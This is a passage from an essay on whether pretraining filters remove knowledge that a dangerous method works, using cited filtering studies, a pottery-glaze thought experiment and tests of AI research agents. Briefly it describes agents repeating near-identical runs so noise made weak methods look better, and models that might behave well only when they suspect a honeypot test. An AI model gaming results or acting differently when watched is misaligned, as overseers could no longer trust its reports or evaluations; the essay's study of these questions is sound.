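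A capable team that had thought the problem hopeless would gain much more. Like Cocks at GCHQ, it could begin without a factory or rare material, and AI models could supply some of the mathematical skill. On the search model, knowing that a method exists should therefore help attackers more in cryptography than in most other fields.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, still opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure and giving defenders time to respond, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which strengthens her argument. If others are likely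 to find them soon anyway, an announcement speeds attackers up by only a few months but can save much more time for defenders who had planned to take years.

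## Whether filters on training data catch such knowledge

News that something works soon spreads to articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and companies train language models on such text. To keep the news from a model, a developer would need a pretraining filter that detects it. Published filters mainly detect technical vocabulary and particular subjects, so they may remove descriptions of a method but leave the news that it works.

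### A blocklist built from scientific papers

O'Brien and colleagues give the most detailed account of such a filter. They wanted to train a language model that had little knowledge of the biology relevant to biological weapons. They used WMDP-Bio to define that knowledge. It is a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects.

The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To compile the list, the researchers had a language model pick out specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers that contained the target knowledge. They told it to choose terms that would be "rare or nonexistent outside of scientific literature" and to exclude words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common. A document with fewer than two of the listed terms stays in the training data without further checks. A classifier, a small model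 trained on labelled examples, then gives every other document a score between 0 and 1. The filter removes documents that score above about 0.01, including many doubtful cases.

O'Brien and colleagues compared versions of the filter by training models from scratch, in a long main stage and a short final stage with more scientific text. The strictest version removed every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 per cent in the final one. Another version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5.0 per cent of documents there.

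| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, each answer judged alone | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the hazard test, but always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original version. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions from the multiple-choice version that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. On this evidence, the filter removed much of the technical knowledge and had little effect on the rest.

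How the filter handles plain statements is much less clear. In a trial on labelled documents, the blocklist flagged 98 per cent of those with the target knowledge, but these were scientific papers, rewritten versions of papers, and web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. A web page that reported a dangerous result in ordinary words could not have entered the trial, so the 98 per cent figure does not measure how often the blocklist catches such pages.

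O'Brien and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They warn that nearly all their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, although the same knowledge could appear in news articles, lectures or exams. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those three forms. However, the instructions for articles and lectures were to keep all technical terminology, numbers and statistical findings. The articles were written for graduate students, and the classifier probably learned little from them about how a newspaper would report the same result.

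The filter removed some ordinary news by mistake, including a story about oil prices during the pandemic. It might also remove a news report of a dangerous result if the report happened to contain terms that trigger the filter.

### Hiding words and marking sentences

A filter can also work on units smaller than documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They aimed to remove information useful in a clinic, such as symptoms, treatments and devices, and to keep health policy, public health and epidemiology.

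The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it can select a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of only the last word. One version of the method replaces the selected tokens with a placeholder, and the other leaves them readable but does not train the model to predict them.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens because most documents mix medical and other text. Only about 23 per cent of their documents contained no medical tokens. When they classified whole documents instead, half the tokens in the documents marked for removal were not medical. Filtering by token also worked better. Their largest model trained with placeholders for the removed tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one thirtieth.

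Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, kept the hazardous text and put a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse otherwise. The company that runs the model controls the marker, so ordinary users get refusals. In their main experiment, correct answers on the hazard test fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent, while the score on biology and general knowledge fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent.

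To decide which sentences to mark, Lee and colleagues collected one group of sentences with words for laboratory manipulation and another with words from clinical medicine and public health, such as "patient", "outbreak" and "survey". They scored every sentence by how much closer its wording was to the laboratory group, and marked the top 40.5 per cent. For cybersecurity, they contrasted hands-on attack techniques with conceptual or defensive discussion. They acknowledge that the score measures resemblance to lists of keywords, and that the line between hazardous and harmless varies by use.

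### What AI companies disclose

O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading AI developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but that none had explained precisely what or how much they removed, how they did it, or how well it worked.

In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic published some of these details about their own experiment. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes a filter that scored whole documents for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter lowered a model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, removing about a third of its advantage over guessing.

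Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so they had a language model write some. It produced harmful documents by answering WMDP questions and harmless ones by answering ordinary science questions. The classifier that did best on these documents did less well than expected on real ones. When the researchers added it to another classifier as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the WMDP questions. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm may be too subtle to define in a short instruction. Documents written as answers to technical questions would also contain few plain reports that somebody had succeeded.

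Other descriptions are much shorter. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new language model in November, lists removing duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, and leaves filters for specific harms to the future. Some developers of biological models exclude whole classes of data instead of judging each item. For example, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the developers of Evo 2, which is trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

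### Four sentences about a glaze

None of these researchers tested whether their filters catch existence or dead-end knowledge, but their published criteria can be applied to a hypothetical case. Suppose a potters' guild wants to keep information about a rival's red glaze out of a language model and copies the published filter designs. It builds a blocklist from technical papers on pottery. Its token filter targets glaze-making but keeps trade news and history, and its sentence score compares workshop words with market words.

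The guild tries four sentences:

1. **Recipe:** "Coat the pot with copper frit and two parts ash, then soak it at cone 9 for six hours."
2. **Approach:** "The rival gets his lasting red from copper."
3. **Existence:** "A rival now sells a red glaze that never fades."
4. **Dead end:** "The rival tried iron for two years, and every pot turned brown."

The recipe is the only sentence that contains specialist terms, which are "frit" (powdered glass) and "cone 9" (a potter's measure of heat).

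The guild also borrows a definition from Lee and colleagues, who counted a model's answer as hazardous if it contained procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details about a particular biological agent that could help someone produce or enhance a biological hazard. This is close to a definition of recipe knowledge.

The results below are reasoning from the published criteria, not measurements.

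| Sentence | Blocklist | Token filter | Sentence score | Hazardous by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Flags it | Hides most of it | Marks it | Yes |
| Approach | Misses it | May hide "copper" | Uncertain | Perhaps, since it names a material |
| Existence | Misses it | Leaves it | Probably leaves it | No |
| Dead end | Misses it | May hide "iron" | Uncertain | Probably not |

The existence sentence does worst because it has almost nothing in common with a technical paper. The guild's document classifier would not help, because it processes only what the blocklist has flagged.

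The token filter's result depends on how broadly the guild defines its target. Rathi and Radford's medical target included the pharmaceutical industry, so an equally broad pottery filter might also hide part of the existence sentence. It would then hide a lot of harmless trade news too.

Whether the blocklist catches a passage can depend more on the wording than on the kind of knowledge. It would miss "Crush the green stones from the north bank with twice as much ash, and bake the pot until morning", even though this is a recipe. It would flag "Copper frit keeps its colour at cone 9", which reveals little more than the approach. Existence knowledge gets past the blocklist mainly because people can state it in ordinary words, whereas a useful recipe usually needs technical ones.

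In biology, some ordinary words might lead a filter to catch such knowledge. Lee and colleagues' list of laboratory words includes "bioweapon" and "dual-use", which journalists and officials also use. A newspaper sentence about a weapons programme might therefore score high, unless words such as "outbreak" and "public health" lowered the score.

Chen and colleagues also tried measuring how often a document used names from a list of dangerous things, a method that might catch news. If the rival called his glaze Everred and that name was on the list, a short article that kept repeating it would score highly. In their experiment, adding this method to the main classifier brought no consistent benefit, but their test would not have shown whether it removed existence knowledge. The method would also miss a new discovery, because it works only for names already on the list.

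### Existence statements beside the details

A technical paper that explains how to make a glaze also shows that someone has made it. A filter that removes the whole paper removes both pieces of knowledge, even if it was designed only to find the instructions.

Filtering out technical papers helps less the further the news has spread. Suppose 100 documents mention the glaze, 40 of them technical papers and 60 of them news stories and histories. Removing the papers leaves 60 mentions, which is probably enough for a model to learn that the glaze exists. If the glaze is new, and only nine papers and one news story mention it, removing the papers leaves one mention.

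A token filter like the guild's would leave every mention in both cases. It would hide the quantities and firing times in the papers but keep statements that the glaze works. Token filtering's precision makes it attractive for removing details but less useful against the knowledge that something works.

The placeholders may themselves reveal information. If the filter hides the word "copper", the approach sentence becomes "The rival gets his lasting red from", followed by a placeholder. A model trained on this text could learn that the glaze exists, that its colour comes from a particular material, and that somebody removed the name. Flerov drew a similar inference from missing physics papers in 1942. Nobody has tested whether models make such inferences from placeholders.

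### A gap that the usual tests would not reveal

The standard hazard test would not show whether a filter had missed existence knowledge, because many of its questions already contain that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reproduce one sample question about which mutations appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air in an experiment on mammals, and another about the likely nature of a modification that made a virus more infectious. Both questions reveal that somebody succeeded and test only whether the model knows the details.

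A model that scores no better than chance on such questions may still have learned every fact they presuppose. O'Brien and colleagues say the test covers historical, technical and tacit knowledge, so some questions may be about what people have achieved, but they report no separate score for those questions.

A few answers that Rathi and Radford published suggest how the knowledge that something works might survive a filter. When they asked their models whether lung cancer can be cured, the model trained with placeholders answered yes and then recommended regular lung cleaning. It seemed to have learned that a cure exists without learning any real treatment. However, the model may just tend to answer yes. When they asked it whether a diabetic eye disease can be corrected, it first answered yes but contradicted this later in the same answer.

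A better test would mix real achievements with fictional ones. The guild could ask a filtered model about 100 glazes, 50 that potters have made and 50 that are fictional. If the model could tell the two groups apart but could not describe how to make any of the real glazes, the filter would have removed the recipes but left the knowledge that those glazes exist.

### Why removing an old fact would achieve little

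Even if filters miss the knowledge that something works, it may not be worth removing. Every adult who might ask a model about nuclear weapons already knows that they work, so hiding this from the model would not slow anyone down.

A user could also restore the missing fact by stating it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and the models did well. Filtering had removed knowledge from the models but not their ability to use information they were given. A user would need to have a recipe already to restore it this way, but one sentence is enough to tell a model that a bomb is possible.

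Removing such a fact would also damage the model's knowledge of history. *Position* (2026), which warns that AI safety methods can also serve censors, notes that simple techniques such as keyword matching can fairly easily remove mentions of specific historical events. A developer could probably remove most references to Hiroshima, but doing so would also remove much of the writing on the Second World War, the Cold War and arms control.

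A model with gaps in its training data might invent an alternative history. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave false answers rather than replies such as "I don't know." When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Their models were small, and a larger one might handle gaps better, but a model trained on no text about the atomic bomb would still have trouble explaining the Cuban missile crisis.

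The harm could spread beyond one company. *Position* points out that filtering a public text dataset affects every model that others later train on it, possibly without knowing it was filtered. A government could use the same method to suppress information about an event that embarrassed it.

A filter aimed at news would also make many mistakes. Anthropic's classifier for detecting dangerous nuclear questions in conversations with its models flagged some harmless discussions of current events. The company recognised them as harmless only when another system reviewed several flagged conversations together. A pretraining filter that evaluates each document separately would not have that context.

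Researchers disagree about whether a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse dangerous requests sensibly. Lee and colleagues varied how many correct hazardous answers they taught their model. When it retained more hazardous knowledge, it was better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones from related fields, though the correlation was moderate (0.54).

Rathi and Radford found that ignorance of medicine could help a model learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, their model with placeholders refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. This may be compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, because Rathi and Radford's model only had to recognise a whole unfamiliar field, whereas Lee and colleagues' model had to separate dangerous virology from ordinary virology. Rathi and Radford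 also found that filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Neither experiment examined existence knowledge separately, but a model that did not know a certain weapon was possible might fail to recognise a request that led towards it.

Knowing that something works helps only those who can supply whatever else is needed, which Cocks could do but Libya could not. A model trained without the technical details may be closer to Libya's position, but this becomes less reassuring as models get better at working out missing details themselves.

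### Recent findings and records of failure

These replies are strongest for facts that everyone knows. If a finding is recent and obscure, most users cannot supply it themselves, and removing it would leave the model's knowledge of history almost intact.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. The existence of the atomic bomb doesn't qualify because countless documents mention it. A result announced only in a conference talk might qualify. Just after Fouchier's talk on H5N1, a developer might have needed to remove only a handful of documents to keep the result out of a model, but a few months later there would have been far too many to remove.

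The opportunity to filter out such knowledge can end within days, as the cryptography rumours of December 2026 showed. A filter could therefore protect only findings that stayed obscure for as long as people used the model. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn from a few examples that slip through, so the filter would also have to remove nearly every mention of a finding.

Such a finding would be hard for a filter to recognise. A classifier learns from examples of what people already consider dangerous, and a new result described in ordinary words may look like any other news. Somebody who understood its importance would have to add it to a list by hand. That list would be an attention hazard, so the developer would have to keep it secret. O'Brien and colleagues took a similar precaution by withholding the documents their filter had removed and blanking out the detailed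 criteria in their published instructions.

A model that can search the web may find a page that the filter removed from its training data, so the developer would have to block the page in the search tool as well. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep control of their models could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. The same arrangement could cover obscure existence knowledge.

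Collections of failed attempts may be more practical to filter than single remarks. A remark that iron turns brown is hard to detect and worth little to a searcher, while a laboratory's record of 800 failed firings could save far more work. A blocklist could flag the materials, temperatures and other technical terms that would fill such a record. The record would probably also be in one database or a few notebooks, so a developer could remove it without filtering the rest of the web.

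However, a classifier that looks for harmful instructions might let the record through, because no entry describes a method that works. The definition that Lee and colleagues used has the same weakness if a judge considers each failure alone, since a single failure is almost no help in making anything. A developer could avoid this problem by excluding the whole source, as Evo 2's developers excluded whole classes of viral genomes. But this would also remove failed reactions that can help train models for harmless chemistry.

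The potter calculation suggests first removing records of failure in subjects where everyone knows that success is possible but few people know how to achieve it. Those records are the most dangerous because known dead ends help most when a searcher is sure that a solution exists. Hiding the success would achieve almost nothing in those subjects, since people already know about it.

Existence knowledge could also matter when the searcher is the model itself. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out writing about how researchers test AI systems for misbehaviour, including honeypots, which are staged situations that seem to let a model misbehave unnoticed. Even without knowing how any particular honeypot works, a model that knew researchers use them could suspect a test in every tempting situation and behave well for that reason. A filter that removed technical descriptions of honeypots but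 left casual references to them would not prevent this.

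## Whether language models can use such knowledge or work it out

Filtering out the news that something works makes sense only if the news would help a model find a method and the model could not infer from the rest of its training data that the thing works.

### A training method that two models had never seen

The research group Epoch AI ran a test that comes close to the first question. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how AI agents tried to invent a new post-training technique, which had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the agents' results with those of SDPO, a technique from a recent paper that has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

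Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. On a generous count the figure is 35 per cent, but Sol's technique made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, which is effectively no improvement. When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs, so random variation made a useless method look better.

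Before Epoch AI finished its write-up, the two companies released newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both did better. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO, but it had searched the code it was given for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but after several experiments went badly, it wrongly concluded that the approach would not work and abandoned it. Neither model matched the original result.

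### What the newer models knew

The newer models' better scores do not show how much it helps to know only that a better technique exists. These models also knew the approach and at least some of the recipe, and they may have been better researchers in general.

Epoch AI made a cleaner comparison by testing the same model, Fable 5, with and without the text of the SDPO paper. Even with the paper, Fable 5 fell short of the original score. A paper contains existence, approach and recipe knowledge together, so its benefit is at most an upper limit on what existence knowledge alone would have added.

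Two more runs would separate the effect of knowing that a better method exists from the effect of knowing its general approach. Epoch AI could tell one copy of Fable 5 only that researchers had beaten the existing method, and by how much. It could tell another copy that the successful technique has a model learn from its own mistakes. The first copy's advantage over an uninformed copy would measure the effect of existence knowledge, and the second copy's advantage over the first would measure the effect of approach knowledge.

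These runs would still not measure the main effect in the search model, where the merchant's news persuades a doubtful potter to start. Epoch AI told its agents to start and paid for the computing, much as Livermore paid the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment. The news could have affected how long the agents persisted, though. Sol and Fable 5 might have kept looking for a real improvement if they had been sure that one existed, or they might have repeated the same runs anyway.

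The agents may also have guessed that the task had a solution, because people seldom set a task they believe is impossible. Someone solving a chess puzzle can likewise assume that a strong move exists, which a player in a game can't. An experimenter who wants to measure how much it helps to be told that a solution exists therefore has to include some impossible tasks, so that the agents have reason to doubt it.

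A researcher could run a cheaper version of the experiment in mathematics by giving copies of one model the same unfamiliar statement. The researcher would tell one copy nothing, another that the statement is true, and a third that somebody has already proved it. A copy that would have divided its time equally between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample can spend twice as long on the proof if it knows that the statement is true. The copy that is told of an existing proof learns more, because a true statement may have no proof short enough for anyone to find. A computer can check the proofs, so the researcher would not have to rely on the model to report whether it succeeded.

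### Predicting which idea will work

A language model may be able to estimate what works without being told. In an early test called BrainBench, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed models two versions of the summary of a neuroscience paper, one with the real results and one with altered results. The models picked the real version 81 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for human experts. However, the models only had to judge the outcome of a study they were given, not come up with the study themselves.

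*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) applied a similar test to AI research. Each question described two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and asked which would score higher in experiments. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. A system built on a model further trained on past comparisons chose correctly in 77 per cent of cases, and in 64 per cent when the ideas were unpublished and it could not have read about them.

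The better predictions came from the extra training, so a developer who tests a model only with ordinary questions may underestimate what it can predict. Such training may not need a large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes fine-tuning models with only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods.

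These predictions are still much less informative than news of a real success. If a question has two equally likely answers, a reliable answer gives one bit of information. An answer that is right 77 per cent of the time gives about 0.22 bits, and one that is right 64 per cent of the time gives about 0.06.

A model that ranks ideas correctly has not learned that any of them works, since the better of two ideas may still be useless. In Weitzman's terms, Pandora can use the ranking to decide which box to open first, but not to find out whether any box holds a prize. From the merchant's news she learns that there is a prize, but not where to look first. A model that could rank ideas well would therefore benefit more from existence knowledge than one that could not, because once it decided to start, it could better choose which ideas to try first.

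A model could also predict whether each idea will work, but its approval provides little information if it approves nearly everything. The title of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes this problem. Suppose the potter asks an adviser who approves every approach that works and nine out of ten of those that fail. If an approach has a 10 per cent chance of working, the adviser's approval raises that chance only to 11 per cent.

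Training can also reduce this problem. The same study trained an open-weight model on scientists' ratings of research ideas. When comparing pairs of biology ideas, the model matched a scientist's judgment of which was more feasible 62 per cent of the time and which was more probable 67 per cent of the time. Scientists agreed with one another about 61 per cent of the time in the study's comparison. The scientists may be wrong, however, so a model that matches their judgments may still fail to predict experimental results.

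### Judging research proposals

The same caution applies to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise good research on AI safety. A language model wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers were confident about and proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

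The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, or in about 55 of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Someone flipping a coin would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4 per cent of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models, so even the best score may be partly luck. Two of these models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to guarantee good judgment of this kind.

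However, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. Some had misread a proposal, but others disagreed about how well a technique would work. With this much disagreement, a model could contradict the researchers and still be right, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

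*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) points to a similar weakness in judging research proposals. For 20 research questions, AI judges agreed less with a human panel's ranking of proposals than individual human reviewers did. Some models gave scores close to the panel's average but ranked the proposals in a different order. A searcher with a limited budget needs the order because it determines what she tries first.

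*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote, in four research areas, with papers that appeared in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as the papers, but rarely the same concrete approaches. In the potter's terms, the models could predict that many potters would soon be working on red glazes, but seldom proposed copper.

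*IdeaTaste* tested whether proposals fail to match any published paper because they are original and good. Experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals trailed the papers most in their expected chance of success, and those with ideas that no human paper shared did worst. However, the experts were predicting success rather than observing it, and the published papers had an advantage because scientists tend to abandon ideas that fail and publish the ones that work.

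Models do much better when they can run experiments. For *TasteVal* (2026), 24 researchers with relevant experience each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about a field, then directed experiments on a problem in it. The same AI model wrote the code for everyone, so the comparison tested how well they chose and interpreted experiments. At least two researchers attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat that standard.

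This result is compatible with the low scores on *TASTE*. A model that is poor at guessing which idea will work can still be good at finding out by experiment, if each experiment takes minutes and costs little. It then has less need to be told what works. In a field where each test takes a laboratory and several months, the model would have to rely on its guesses, and a report of someone's success would be more useful to it. The French physicists who had to wait almost a year to test Carayol's design were in that position.

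### Clues scattered through the training data

A model may not need to predict anything if its training data contains enough evidence that somebody has already succeeded. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained language models on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name. No document named the hidden city. The trained model could still identify it as Paris and answer questions about it, without being given the distances in its prompt or reasoning step by step. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts.

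This is a problem for any filter that judges documents one at a time. Suppose a potters' guild removes from a model's training data every statement that a rival has a red glaze that never fades. Three harmless facts remain: the rival has stopped buying red paint, his customers no longer return faded pots, and he has hired guards for his kiln. Suppose the model starts with a 10 per cent chance that he has such a glaze, and that each fact is three times as likely if he has it as if he doesn't, independently of the others. One fact alone would raise the chance to 25 per cent, and all three would raise it to 75 per cent. The guild cannot delete every fact of this kind without deleting most news about the rival.

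The clues in the experiment were unusually helpful, because many exact distances pointed to the same place. A recent discovery might leave only a few vague traces, each with an innocent explanation. The rival's guards, for example, may be protecting his money, and Flerov could infer from the missing physics papers that there was a secret, but not that a bomb would work.

Inferring that a recipe exists should usually be easier than inferring the recipe itself. Once the model infers that the rival has a glaze, it still needs 3.3 bits of information to choose among ten approaches, and none of the three clues helps with that. So a filter might keep the recipe from a model without preventing it from inferring that one exists.

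### What general data could not supply

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* measures how much detail a model can recover from data on related subjects, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Some of the models were trained on all the available proteins, and others on the same collection without viral proteins. The researchers then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements.

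Larger models normally predict better. From the smallest size (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion), the score on viral proteins, where 1 is a perfect ranking, rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but only 0.071 for the filtered models, or 36 per cent as much. On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones. Larger models could therefore make only limited use of general data to compensate for the missing proteins.

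The 36 per cent figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 60. The researchers trained each model only once, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss. The filter in this comparison also left in some non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, so part of the improvement may have come from these proteins rather than from general principles.

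Some knowledge did carry over. The researchers took their largest model with the strictest filter, which also removed the close relatives, and trained it further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 per cent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead.

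Anyone who had the removed protein data could restore the lost ability by training the model further on it, which cost less than 80 dollars in computing even for the largest model. For these models, the filter is therefore only as effective as the controls on access to the removed data, and most of that data is public.

This does not rule out that a model could infer existence knowledge. A model needs many specific facts to predict the effects of mutations well, whereas whether something works is a single fact that a few clues might reveal. The study is better evidence about recipe knowledge, which a filter seems able to keep from a model that has only general data.

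### An experiment with invented glazes

Researchers could measure the value of existence and dead-end knowledge with training sets on a harmless subject. Suppose a researcher programs a simulated kiln with its own invented chemistry, so that no model can have learned the answers from ordinary text. As in the earlier examples, each glaze has ten possible approaches, and at most one of them works. A firing costs one coin, and success earns 12. She invents 400 glazes, half of them possible and half impossible.

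She then writes four training sets that share background material, including the rules of the kiln and the histories of thousands of other glazes. About half of those glazes turned out to be possible, so a model has good reason to doubt any new one. The sets differ only in what they add about the 400 test glazes. The first adds nothing, the second adds true statements that somebody has made the possible ones, the third adds reports that five approaches to a glaze failed, and the fourth adds both the statements and the reports.

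The potter's arithmetic predicts how a sensible searcher would treat a possible glaze after reading each set:

| Statements in the training set | Chance she gives the glaze | Expected profit from searching | Firings needed to find it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | −1.75 coins | 5.5 |
| Dead ends | 0.33 | −0.33 coins | 3 |
| Existence | 1 | 6.5 coins | 5.5 |
| Both | 1 | 9 coins | 3 |

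She should start only when she knows the glaze exists, and the reports of failure should then save her 2.5 firings. The experiment would show whether language models behave the same way.

An added statement that somebody has made a glaze also draws attention to that glaze, and this alone could affect a model. The other sets therefore need neutral sentences that mention the glaze equally often, such as "Potters often talk about a red glaze that never fades."

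The reports of failure should cover five approaches that someone chose at random before testing them. If the researcher instead picked five approaches she already knew did not work, the reports would be no evidence about whether the glaze was possible, and the chance in the second row would be 0.5.

Next she trains identical copies of a model on the four sets. She repeats this several times, because a single training run can go unusually well or badly. Each model then gets a budget and the use of the kiln. She records whether it starts on a glaze, which approaches it tries and when it stops. With 200 possible glazes in each condition, she would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 90 per cent in the share that the models find.

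A model might fail to use the news because it never learned it. The researcher can check this by asking each model, before it uses the kiln, which glazes somebody has made. She can also vary how often each statement appears, and give some models the statement in the prompt instead. If a model uses the news only when it is in the prompt, a filter would give little protection, since any user could supply the statement.

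A fifth training set could address the second question. It would leave out any statement that someone had made a test glaze and include only scattered clues, such as the rival's guards and the paint he didn't buy. If models trained on this set started work on the possible glazes as often as models that had read the plain statement, removing the statement would have made no difference.

The results might also differ between models that choose their own projects and agents that work on whatever a user assigns. An agent told to use its whole budget will start whether or not it has heard that the thing works, so that knowledge may hardly affect it. Reports of failure would still let it skip experiments that have already failed. For such agents, a developer might have more reason to filter out records of failed experiments than announcements of success, although an announcement could still persuade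 a person to assign the task.

The kiln would make the search easier than real research because it gives every model a complete list of approaches. To test whether news of a success helps a model think of something new, the researcher could leave the working approach off the list and let the models propose their own. The models would then have to come up with ideas as well as do the calculations, as scientists at Limeil did before Carayol wrote his paper.
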